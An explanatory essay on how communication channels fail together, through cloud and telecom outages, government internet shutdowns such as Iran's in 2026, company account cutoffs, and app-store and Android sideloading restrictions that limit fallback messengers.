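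Meta's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours and took down WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook together. Meta's engineers later explained that it began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to check the capacity of the private network linking the company's data centres disconnected all of them. An automatic check should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. When Meta's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, lost contact with the data centres, they withdrew from the internet, as they were set to do. Phones could then no longer look up WhatsApp's address.

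The outage also disabled the tools engineers would have used to fix it. Meta had to send people to the data centres, where security measures designed to keep intruders out slowed them down.

Someone in Brazil who ran a small business through WhatsApp and advertised it on Instagram lost both channels at once, and couldn't fall back on Messenger either. Ordinary calls and texts still worked, and because WhatsApp uses phone numbers, the owner could reach WhatsApp contacts that way. Contacts known only through Instagram or Messenger might have no number attached.

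Many of the displaced users turned to other apps. Pavel Durov said Telegram gained more than 70 million new users that day, and that some people in the Americas found the app slow as a result. This fits the TikTok experiment described earlier, in which people found other apps more valuable when everyone had to leave together. But WhatsApp alone had about two billion users, and 70 million is less than 4% of that. Anyone who relied on a free allowance of WhatsApp data would also have had to pay for data to use Telegram.

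The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025, which took down Signal and Snapchat, began in the company's data centres in Virginia. Amazon traced it to the software that keeps the internet address of one of its databases up to date. Two copies of the software were running at different speeds. The slower copy replaced a newer entry with an old one, and the other copy then deleted that entry during its clean-up, which left the database with no address. Engineers restored the address in about three hours. By then other Amazon services that used the database had built up backlogs, and a full recovery took about 15 hours.

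The useful fallbacks that day were apps that ran on a different company's computers. Meta has its own data centres, so WhatsApp was a better fallback for Signal users than Snapchat, even though privacy-minded people often choose Signal to avoid Meta. Few users could have known this in advance, because app makers don't usually tell them which cloud company they rent from.

Nine days later, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also failed. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how a software defect let a faulty configuration through, after which Microsoft blocked further changes and reinstalled the last version known to work. Because the two largest cloud companies had their long outages on different days, a service that could run on either would have survived both outages, while one that needed both companies would have gone down twice.

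### When emergency calls fail

Telephone networks are interoperable, but they can still fail much as proprietary messengers do. When the Rogers network failed in Canada and the Optus network in Australia, people could not reach emergency services.

Rogers, one of Canada's three big telecom operators, lost its mobile and home internet services across the country on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, staff had removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the centre of the network, and the excess made them crash. More than 12 million customers lost service in the outage, which lasted about 26 hours. Both services ran on the same core network, so a household that bought both from Rogers could not use one as a fallback for the other. Interac, the country's main debit-card system, also relied on Rogers, so many shops could take only cash or credit cards.

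The engineers also needed the failed network to reach the equipment and to talk to one another, and some had no working phone until they got SIM cards from other companies. Meta's staff had faced much the same problem nine months earlier.

Phones can normally use any available network for emergency calls, but on 8 July this fallback failed for many Rogers customers. The company's masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them even though calls could not go through. If the masts had lost power, the phones would have looked for another network.

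On 18 September 2025, a routine firewall upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms operator, stopped calls to the national emergency number, 000, from getting through in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and a small part of New South Wales. Hundreds of calls failed over more than 13 hours, and authorities linked deaths to the outage. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's monitoring did not detect the fault, and customers who rang to complain knew about it before managers did. Some phones switched to a rival network and got through, but others kept trying Optus.

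In both countries, the fallback that worked was a phone on another network, such as a neighbour's mobile or a landline from a different company. One was usually close by, because no single operator served everyone. Callers still had to think of borrowing it, and Optus customers had little reason to suspect the network because ordinary calls still worked. Someone alone with a medical emergency may not have had time to find a neighbour. Canadian operators later agreed to carry each other's emergency calls and to help one another during major outages. Such an agreement can help only if a phone switches networks when it should, which some older handsets can't do because of network closures.

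### The arithmetic of shared dependency

In most of these outages, channels that looked separate failed together. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone has two ways to send a message, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the other no more likely, both are down at the same time for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 53 minutes.

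If half of each channel's downtime instead comes from one shared component, such as a cloud company, that component's failures shut down both channels 0.5% of the time, or 43.8 hours a year. The remaining failures are independent and overlap for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, which adds 13 minutes. Both channels are down together for about 44 hours a year, 50 times as long as before, although each channel on its own is just as reliable.

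If two channels are each down a fraction *p* of the time, and a share *s* of that downtime comes from a component they share, both are down at once for roughly *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)² of the time. When *p* is small, the squared term is tiny, so the shared component accounts for almost all the time both channels are down.

| Share of each channel's downtime that comes from the common component | Time per year when both are down |
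|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours |

Even a shared component that causes only one failure in a hundred doubles the time that both channels are down. Two services may therefore not be reliable backups for each other, even if they have different owners and usually fail on different days. Signal and Snapchat may each have dozens of small faults unrelated to Amazon, but Amazon outages will still cause most of the time that both are down.

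Adding more apps that rely on the same component hardly helps. A third would reduce the 44 hours a year with no channel by only about 13 minutes. A far less reliable channel would help more if it were independent. If the third option were a neighbour's landline and nobody answered the door 10% of the time, it would be unavailable ten times as much as either app, but it would cut the 44 hours to about four and a half.

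The 1% and the 50% are illustrations, and nobody has good figures for how much downtime real messaging services share. The companies know which suppliers they use but rarely publish the details, and a dependency may be discovered only when it fails. Teams and Exchange Online became more dependent on each other 15 hours before the outage, so a list of their gateways from the previous day would have been out of date. Some shared dependencies are also unavoidable, since all of these channels need electricity.

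### Are large platforms more reliable than what they replaced?

Large platforms may fail less often on average than small systems. A company like Microsoft can afford spare servers in many places and engineers who work through the night, while a small firm with its own mail server may have one machine and one technician, who is sometimes away. Defenders of large platforms can fairly ask why anyone should prefer a system with more downtime.

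Figures for email mostly support the claim that large platforms are more reliable. Google said that Gmail was available 99.984% of the time in 2010, or down for about seven minutes a month. Using survey figures from the research firm Radicati, it claimed that this was 32 times better than the average email system, which would mean that the average organisation lost its email for about 45 hours a year. Google was advertising its own product and the figures are old, but the difference is so large that Gmail would still be more reliable even if Google had exaggerated considerably.

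Microsoft promises its customers 99.9% availability and owes them a partial refund if it falls short, according to Messageware (2026). This allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, and the November outage alone used up more than two and a half years' allowance. Another outage, in January, lasted more than nine hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026). A customer affected throughout both outages would have lost about 33 hours of service, which is an availability of roughly 99.6% over a year. That is still better than the average email system in Google's comparison.

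Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures of the American telephone network between 1992 and 1994 and found that it was available more than 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. His data covered only failures large enough that companies had to report them, which excluded fallen lines and broken handsets, so the true figure for a household must have been lower. Still, someone who has replaced phone calls with a messaging app has probably not gained reliability.

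These are all averages, and two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. If a thousand organisations each lose their email for 24 hours a year, their average availability is 99.73%. If each runs its own server and the failures are independent, about three are down at any given moment, and it would be very unusual for more than a dozen to be down together. If they all use one platform, all thousand lose their email during the same 24 hours.

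Two organisations can email each other only when both of their systems work. If each system is down for 24 hours a year, organisations with separate servers usually lose different hours and are out of contact for nearly 48. On a shared platform, they lose the same 24 hours. It would therefore be better for everyone's email to fail at once if the only harm from an outage were the number of emails people could not exchange.

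A shared platform is worse than separate systems when organisations rely on each other for help. Imagine ten clinics in one county that each lose their messaging system for one day a year, making ten lost clinic-days in total, and a relief team with enough staff and spare phones to support two clinics at a time. If the clinics use separate systems that fail on random and independent days, three will fail on the same day about once in 1,100 years, so the team can nearly always cope. If all ten use one platform, they all lose service on the same day each year, and eight of them get no help.

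Informal help also depends on people using different networks. During the Rogers outage, a customer could borrow a phone from a neighbour who used Bell. If everyone in Canada had used the same network, there would have been no working phone to borrow. Fallbacks can also become overloaded when too many people turn to them at once, as Telegram did in 2021. A switchboard that can handle calls from the parents of one school may not cope when every school in the city asks parents to ring.

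Large failures have some advantages over small ones. When everyone's email is down, people know about it and are more likely to forgive a missed deadline than when one firm says its server has broken. A failure that makes the news also gets the attention of the best engineers. These advantages help with late paperwork, but they did not help the hotel guests or the people who could not reach an ambulance.

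Splitting a platform into many smaller ones would not by itself stop them from failing at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Thousands of organisations owned and ran these computers separately, but the computers failed within hours of each other because they all had the same software. A thousand independent mail servers would face the same risk if they all installed the same updates automatically.

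## Who can cut people off on purpose, and how often does it happen?

Whoever controls a chokepoint can deliberately cause outages like the accidental ones at Microsoft, Meta and Rogers, and can choose who loses service and when.

### How a hub gives its controller power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how some governments came to hold this power over people outside their borders. The theory starts with the shape of networks. Suppose 100 people want to be able to call one another. They need 4,950 lines to connect every pair directly, but only 100 to connect everyone to one exchange. The exchange is much cheaper, but it changes who can disconnect whom. Isolating one person takes cutting 99 lines in the first network and only one in the second.

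Farrell and Newman call this power to deny service the chokepoint effect. Whoever controls the exchange can also see who is calling whom. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else. Encryption can hide what people say, but the controller may still learn who is talking and when.

Real networks rarely have a single exchange, but many have a few hubs with far more connections than other members. Newcomers tend to join the best-connected hubs, and network effects then keep them there. Companies usually build hubs to save money or win a market, and governments later find other uses for them. Before the internet, when Britain was the hub of world trade, finance and insurance, its military planners could use that position to see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

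A government can use a hub as a weapon only if it has legal authority over the hub, usually because the company that runs it is based in that country, and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the company orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies, acting together, met both conditions for SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country, so the theory predicted that it could monitor internet users but not shut other states out.

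Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried. They argued that dependence is usually mutual, that the world has several hubs, and that smaller players form links with each other over time. Farrell and Newman reply that the main networks have become more centralised and that individual users can do little about it in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change over a longer period. A government that fears a foreign hub can build its own, as Russia has with Max, but its citizens then depend on a hub their own government controls.

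Farrell and Newman write mainly about states coercing other states, but the same reasoning applies within a country. A government can disconnect its own population if a few companies carry all the international traffic and no court will stop the government's orders to them.

### How often governments do it

The two main counts of internet shutdowns differ widely. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report by Rosson and Anthonio for the campaign group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The Internet Society, a non-profit, recorded 916 in 61 countries from 2019 to 2025, according to Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*. That is an average of about 131 a year, less than half of Access Now's figure for 2025.

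Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counts. Access Now's total includes 94 blocks of particular platforms, 18 shutdowns imposed from outside the country, and 14 cases in which authorities or armed groups stopped people from using satellite internet. Some of those responsible were hackers or rebel forces. Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) deals mainly with disruptions that governments order or carry out, and does not yet track suspected attacks from abroad. It also tends to group related blocks together, so China's long-running ban on Google, Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and other services counts as one event.

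TikTok went offline in the United States for 14 hours in January 2025 under a law that required its Chinese owner to sell it. Access Now counts this as the country's first shutdown, while the Internet Society lists none for North America.

Both organisations miss events. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* says that Russia probably imposed hundreds or thousands of disruptions in 2025, mostly justified as a defence against drones. Access Now had catalogued only 17 inside Russia. If it verified a few hundred more, Russia would be far ahead of Myanmar, which tops the list with 95. The rise in Access Now's worldwide total from 304 in 2024 to 313 in 2025 is therefore too small to be good evidence that disruptions became more common.

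In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Many of the short ones are attempts to stop cheating in school exams, mostly in Iraq, Syria, Algeria and India. There were 17 exam shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Blocks on particular services can last much longer, and those still active have run for a median of more than 900 days.

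Governments may also copy their neighbours' shutdowns. Among countries with no earlier shutdown on record, the chance of a first one in a given year was 9.5% if a bordering country had one the year before, and about 1% otherwise. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so the Internet Society does not claim that one shutdown causes the next.

These totals don't measure harm well, because a morning without internet in one district counts the same as a cut of several months to a whole country. Many people also lost contact when they most needed it, since conflict was behind 125, or 40%, of the shutdowns that Access Now counted in 2025. In Tamu township in Myanmar, an aid worker told reporters that people had learned to take cover as soon as their phones lost signal, because air strikes tended to follow.

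### Iran, 28 February to 26 May 2026

Iran cut off the internet twice in early 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests in which the security forces killed thousands of people. Traffic partly recovered from 27 January, according to Cloudflare (2026). The second began on 28 February, shortly after the first American and Israeli air strikes. *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), by the Iranian digital rights organisation Filterwatch, reports that traffic on the three main operators dropped sharply at about 10:30 and was close to zero by 15:30.

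The authorities did this without cutting cables. Networks continually send each other announcements of the addresses they can reach. Most of Iran's announcements stayed in place while its traffic fell below 1% of normal, which Cloudflare took as a sign of filtering or whitelisting (blocking everything except approved users and services). The government could keep this up for months because it had spent nearly 20 years building the National Information Network, a domestic network that works without the rest of the internet. That network had faltered in January but kept running with little disruption in February.

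Most people lost Google Search, Wikipedia, WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and X, as ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) describes. Other channels fared differently in the first week:

| Channel | State in the first week |
|---|---|
| Iranian websites and messengers | Working, with minor disruption |
| Calls and texts within Iran | Working again after trouble in the first hours |
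| Calls from Iran to other countries | Working, mainly through operators' roaming packages |
| Calls from other countries to Iran | Blocked |
| Texts between Iran and other countries | Mostly restricted or delayed |
| Starlink satellite internet | Working for the few who had access to a terminal |

Iranians could therefore still phone a relative in another city, but relatives abroad had to wait for a call. Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* (2026) includes interviews with 20 people, who are not a representative sample. One woman said that her mother, who lives alone, used to video-call two sisters in the United States several times a week and had become much more depressed without the calls.

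Domestic messengers such as Bale and Eitaa partly replaced the foreign services that the shutdown cut off. Many interviewees resented having to use them, and teenagers described censoring themselves because they felt watched. The shutdown moved people to services that the state could monitor more easily, so the chokepoint effect strengthened the panopticon effect. Some people refused to switch, and one interviewee estimated that 90% of those who had given up on the global internet had not moved to Iranian apps either.

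Officials, favoured journalists and others stayed online using "white SIM cards", phone lines that the state exempts from its blocks. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) followed 97 verified X accounts based in Iran. About 90 of them published more than 40,000 posts between 28 February and 23 April, and many of the posts claimed military victories. ASL19 drew its sample from a website that tracks accounts with this kind of access, so the figures don't measure how many Iranians had it. But the government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, confirmed in March that access went to those "who can better deliver the message".

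Some people could also pay for a connection. The Internet Pro scheme sold access to businesses that proved their identity and held a licence, at about 5 US cents a gigabyte, or 25 cents for sites that Iran normally filters. Everyone else had to use the black market. Payande (2026) found in *The price of access* that a gigabyte there cost 4 to 7 million rials, or 40 to 70 times the price before the war. Filterwatch's interviewees whose work depended on the internet often paid between $5.88 and $17.65 per gigabyte. Someone earning Iran's minimum wage of about 48 cents an hour would have to work 12 to 37 hours to buy one gigabyte at those prices.

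People found two main ways around the shutdown without the state's permission. One was Delta Chat, a messenger that sends encrypted messages through ordinary email servers, which anyone can run. Volunteers had set up servers inside Iran, so it kept working over the domestic network, though not for messages abroad. Filterwatch estimated that it had about a million active accounts but could not verify the number. The other was Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Owners of smuggled terminals shared their connections with friends and family over the domestic network, which could extend a terminal's reach by up to 20 times. Terminals sold for as much as $4,000.

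Sharing and buying access were both dangerous. In 2025, Iran had made unauthorised Starlink use a crime punishable by prison, or possibly by death for anyone convicted of using it to spy. During the war, police texted some people, threatening to block their phone lines if they kept connecting to the international internet. The authorities also warned that trying to reach it could count as "collaborating with the enemy", according to Index on Censorship (2026).

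Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that the government called the shutdown a military necessity. NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation, accepts that active fighting gave the government a much better reason than it had in January. But the shutdown continued for seven weeks after a ceasefire began on 8 April. The exemptions also weaken the argument, since a spy with a white SIM card could have kept working.

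Iran's cutoff ended after a dispute within the state, described in Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a new committee on 12 May, which voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access. The next day, as connections began to return, a court suspended the committee's powers, but the restoration went ahead. A government-published survey found that only 8.2% of Iranians wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

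By 28 May, international traffic had reached about 60% of its pre-January level. Instagram and YouTube remained heavily restricted, as they had been before the protests. Google's text-message security codes were also failing to reach Iranian phones, so many people who were back online still couldn't get into their accounts.

The monitoring group NetBlocks called this the longest nationwide outage ever recorded, according to SBS (2026). The Internet Society's data include an earlier national shutdown of 102 days, so the record probably depends on how complete an outage must be to count. Very few shutdowns have lasted nearly as long.

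### When a company decides

Companies can cut people off too, although it is often hard to tell who made the decision. On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order barred American companies from providing services to Khan. That May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

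Microsoft (2025) replied on 28 May that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but did not say who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in June that Microsoft had suspended the official's account, had described this as a decision made in consultation with the court, and had since changed its policies.

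In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told a committee of British MPs that the ICC had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In all these versions of events, Khan lost his account because of the American sanctions. They also fit Microsoft's denial, which covers the court as a whole but not its prosecutor. Claims that Microsoft cut off the ICC are therefore wrong, but the denial gives little reassurance to other officials who might lose their accounts.

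Farrell and Newman did not expect the United States to be able to shut other states out of internet communications. Khan's case doesn't refute this, because he isn't a state, but it shows that sanctions law can work as the missing institution, at least against named individuals.

Decisions about Starlink coverage in Ukraine rested with its owner, Elon Musk. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukraine was sending sea drones to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied on X that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency Ukrainian request to activate it as far as Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate case, in which Musk had ordered engineers to cut existing coverage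 in areas including parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The Crimea case is better established because Musk described it himself. He refused to extend Starlink service rather than withdrawing it, and he had a serious reason, but one businessman decided where a country at war could use its main satellite link. The US Defense Department later signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave a government more say.

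In early 2023 Twitter, which Musk had recently bought, announced that it would start charging for the interface that lets other organisations' software post automatically. That April, an American tsunami warning centre told its Twitter followers that new limits on automated posts meant it could no longer publish every warning there. New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter, saying it did not pay technology platforms to carry them. On 2 May Twitter restored free access for public bodies' weather, transport and emergency alerts, and the transport authority returned two days later.

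Twitter did not seem to want to block tsunami warnings, and the harm was probably small because both bodies had other ways to reach the public. But they had come to rely on a free service that its owner could change at short notice, and the harm would have been much worse if either had closed its other channels.

Companies sometimes cut off states as well. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry was using, after an internal review supported parts of a Guardian report on how the ministry used them. Microsoft used the same power here as when it disconnected Khan, though people who think that decision was wrong may well approve of this one.

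### Is private ownership the danger?

These cases are evidence that private control can leave users with little recourse, but not that private ownership is the main danger. In Iran the government cut people off, and a private company's satellites were one of the few ways to stay connected.

On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy communications minister, warned that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, took his words from posts on X, some by Persian-language news outlets, and found no other official who had repeated the claim. It interprets the remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. Cutting the power would also stop hospitals, banks and water pumps, while terminals with batteries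 or generators might stay online.

Governments can restrict satellite internet even though it bypasses their cables and masts, because users have to keep their terminals where police can search. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 cases of satellite internet restrictions in 2025, up from four the year before, including raids, confiscations and new licensing rules. In Chad, the authorities cut off two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees for Starlink, the only internet service there.

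Users who escape one controller usually come to depend on another:

| Arrangement | Whose control it weakens | Whose control it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic network with a few international gateways, as in Iran | Foreign companies and foreign governments | The national government |
| A global messenger or cloud service, such as WhatsApp or Microsoft 365 | The user's own government, unless it blocks the service | The company, and the government of the country where it is based |
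| Satellite internet, such as Starlink | Governments that control the local cables and masts | SpaceX, and the US government |
| Many independent servers inside the country, as with Delta Chat in Iran | Any single company, and foreign governments | The people who run the servers, though the state still controls the network between them |

Which of these is safest depends on who is likely to want to cut the user off. An Iranian protester has good reason to prefer an American company to an Iranian one, while an ICC prosecutor has good reason to avoid American companies. SpaceX was free to decide whom to serve when it refused Ukrainians coverage near Crimea and when it gave Iranians free service from January 2026. The Iranians had no more right to the service than the Ukrainians did.

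The shutdown counts can't show whether companies or governments cut off more people, because they leave out most of the accounts that companies suspend. Nearly all of those suspensions affect one person at a time. Governments are clearly responsible for most cases in which whole towns or countries lose contact at once. A company with billions of users could do something similar, but its owner would lose money, while a government that fears an uprising may accept the damage.

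The calculation about shared dependencies applies to whoever controls a service as well as to its components. WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal belong to three different organisations, but for most Iranians all three depended on the same gateways, so one government could block them together. Khan had a better fallback because Proton is a Swiss company, outside the direct reach of the order through which he lost his Microsoft account. Because email is an open standard, he could also keep writing to the same people.

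## What do closed devices stop their owners from doing?

Some chokepoints are inside the phone. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), published a year after the first iPhone went on sale, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain divided devices by who can change them. Anyone can write programs for a "generative" device, such as a personal computer, without the maker's permission. With a "tethered appliance", such as a games console, only the maker or its chosen partners can easily change the software, and the maker can keep changing it after the sale.

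Zittrain saw that if anyone can program a machine, anyone can also write a virus for it. He expected viruses, spam and identity theft to get worse until people gave up their freedom for security and bought closed appliances. Governments could then use the makers' control over these devices for government purposes. One of his examples was car navigation systems that companies had reconfigured, at the demand of law enforcement, to eavesdrop on people in the car.

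A critic at Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, called this a false choice because people can own both tethered and open devices. For a long time the critic seemed to be right. Apple opened its App Store to outside developers within months of the book's publication, personal computers still run almost anything, and Android phones let their owners install apps from any source. But an open laptop doesn't help people whose only computer is a phone, and Google's head of Android, Sameer Samat, has said that many people are in that position, according to Slashdot's *Google Details New 24-Hour Process To Sideload Unverified Android Apps* (2026). Google is now restricting Android too, and gives the reason that Zittrain predicted.

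Companies can have a financial motive for closing a device, as well as a security one. Apple has charged commissions of up to 30% on sales through its store, which would be harder to collect if developers could sell their apps elsewhere.

### How a phone refuses software

Phones use code signing to identify where a program came from. The developer signs the program with a secret key, and the phone checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has since altered the program. Android developers have traditionally made their own keys, which phones have used mainly to confirm that an update came from the same developer as the original app. On an iPhone, the signature must trace back to Apple.

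For most iPhone owners, the App Store is the only source of apps. Apple has had to allow rival stores in the European Union since 2024 and in Japan since 2025, but it still checks the apps they carry. An owner with a computer and a free Apple account can also sign an app for their own phone, but the app stops working after seven days unless they sign it again. Websites don't need Apple's approval, but a web page in the iPhone's browser can't pass Bluetooth messages to a nearby phone.

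Replacing the operating system would avoid these rules, so makers lock the start-up software as well. When the phone starts, a small program built into the chip checks the signature on a second program before running it. The second program then checks the operating system. Only Apple can sign an operating system for an iPhone. Owners of Google's Pixel phones can turn off the lock, but doing so erases the phone's data so that a thief cannot read it. Some other makers and phone companies don't allow owners to turn off the lock.

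Owners of unlocked phones can install systems such as LineageOS, a version of Android made by volunteers. Their phones may then fail Play Integrity, a Google service that apps use to check whether a phone and its software are in an approved state. Many banking apps don't work on phones that fail. In early 2024, some owners of modified phones could no longer send RCS messages through Google's messaging app, though they could still send SMS. Google said this was a measure against spam.

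### Why Bluetooth messengers struggle in a pocket

Bitchat, a messenger developed by the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. It needs no mobile network or server, so it is an obvious fallback during an outage. It works best if phones keep relaying messages while they are in people's pockets, but phone makers limit what apps can do in the background.

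When an iPhone app goes into the background, iOS looks for nearby Bluetooth devices less often. It also moves the app's Bluetooth identifier to a part of the signal where only another Apple device looking for that exact identifier can find it. Android apps can keep running if they display a permanent notification, though some phone makers' battery-saving software stops them anyway.

In 2020, Apple's limits on Bluetooth access hampered a contact-tracing app that Britain's health service was testing. The app, which used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together, detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. A rival system that Apple and Google had built into their own software detected 99% of both, although it was worse at judging distance. The iPhone's radio was capable of this detection, but Apple did not give outside apps the same access to it. These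 figures don't measure how well a messaging app would work, since sending a message takes a longer connection than detecting a nearby phone.

Apple has reasons for the limits, since constant scanning drains the battery and shops could use it to track customers. Apple made an exception for the pandemic system because it approved of the purpose, and an emergency messenger would need a similar exception.

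Apple can also restrict its own features. Protesters in China used AirDrop, which sends files between nearby Apple devices, to spread anti-government leaflets. In November 2022 Apple changed the setting that let iPhones in China receive files from strangers. Owners could no longer leave it on, because it switched off after ten minutes. Apple said this would reduce unwanted files, and it extended the limit worldwide the following month.

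### Apps that stores removed

By April 2026 Apple had removed Bitchat from its Chinese App Store. China's internet regulator cited a rule requiring a security assessment for apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to MacTech's *Apple removes Bitchat from its Chinese App Store* (2026).

India followed in October. *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores* (Senjo M R, 2026) reported that Bitchat disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores after an order from the IT ministry. The app had earlier come under scrutiny during protests by a group called the Cockroach Janta Party. Government sources objected that anyone could turn on Bluetooth and send messages through several hops, according to The Hitavada's *Bitchat’s removal* (2026). That is how the app works, so its developers could not have met the objection by removing some content. Prokerala's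 *Apple removes 'Bitchat' from 'India App Store' after MeitY order* (2026) reported that Apple's notice also ended access to test versions in India.

Stores have removed other apps at politically important moments:

- In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to follow police movements. Apple said that people had used it to ambush officers. The website version kept working.
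- On 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app from Alexei Navalny's movement that recommended candidates to opposition voters. Russia had threatened the companies' local staff with prosecution.
- In April 2024 WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram disappeared from Apple's Chinese store. Apple said the internet regulator had ordered it to remove apps on national security grounds.
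- In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people in the United States report sightings of immigration agents. The attorney general had demanded this, saying that the app put agents in danger.

A government can get an app removed by sending one order to the company that runs the app store, instead of searching millions of phones. Existing copies of Bitchat keep working, as Max's did in Russia, so removal most affects people who wait for an emergency before looking for it. Android owners can still download an app from its developer's website, while most iPhone owners cannot. Roughly 95% of smartphones in India run Android, so most owners there could still install a removed app.

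### Google's new rule for Android developers

Google is narrowing this route. In August 2025 it announced that it would require apps on certified Android devices, which come with Google's services, to come from developers whose identity it had verified. F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, estimates that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

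The rule took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, it so far applies only to apps from seven stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, and not to apps that people download directly. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a worldwide rollout will begin with the same stores in January 2027 and extend to every source over several months.

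A developer who wants to distribute an app freely pays $25, provides government identification and registers the app's name and signing key. When someone installs the app for the first time, software on the phone checks that Google has a record of both. Several routes remain for unregistered apps:

| Route | Limit |
|---|---|
| "Advanced flow", a setting for experienced users | The owner has to wait 24 hours the first time |
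| Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool | It usually takes a computer and some technical knowledge |
| Free account for students and hobbyists | At most 50 devices, each of which the developer must authorise |
| Phone managed by an employer | The employer's IT department chooses the apps |
| Countries under sanctions | Google does not check developers there |

The last exemption should cover Iran, although Google doesn't list the countries.

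To install unregistered apps through Android's advanced flow, the owner turns on a setting in the developer options, confirms that nobody is pressuring them and restarts the phone. A day later, they can allow these apps for a week or indefinitely (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google designed these steps to stop scammers who stay on the line and talk a frightened victim through the installation. Restarting cuts off the call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim time to think (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*).

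The wait is a bigger problem in an internet shutdown, when someone may need a new messenger that evening. According to Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025), the phone will keep a list of the most popular registered apps but may need a connection to check others. Someone who copies a little-known messenger from a friend's phone could have trouble installing it even if its developer has registered. Code analyses reported in heise online's *Android* suggested that the phone would warn offline users that it couldn't verify the developer. People who have already set up the advanced flow should have less difficulty.

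F-Droid usually builds and signs the apps in its store itself, so an app may exist in two versions with the same name but different keys. Google plans to favour the version with more installs. F-Droid argues that it cannot force developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps itself would amount to seizing the rights to distribute them. It said the registration rule would end the project as people know it.

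Other critics worry about Google's power. The digital rights group EFF argues that registration could help Google maintain its app store monopoly. The campaign Keep Android Open is wrong that the rule has "no opt-out", because the advanced flow is one. Its better argument is that Google can change or withdraw the flow without updating the operating system or asking the phone's owner.

Google (2025) replied that sideloading, or installing apps from outside the official store, is "fundamental to Android" and will stay. Google also says it won't publish developers' identities, but Android Authority noted that Google did not promise to keep them from governments, which matters to anyone writing a messenger for dissidents. The free account avoids the identity check but limits an app to 50 phones, so a messenger released that way is of little use to a protest movement.

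Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs, so most people will notice no change. But the share of installs is a poor measure of what they might lose in an emergency, because a fallback messenger may have very few users until the usual one stops working.

Google is making some rival stores easier to use. Under a programme that began on 1 December 2026, approved stores get one-tap installation and automatic updates on the newest version of Android, mostly outside the United States and Europe. They pay $10,000 a year, according to Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026). A large company can easily afford the fee, but it is a lot for a store run by volunteers.

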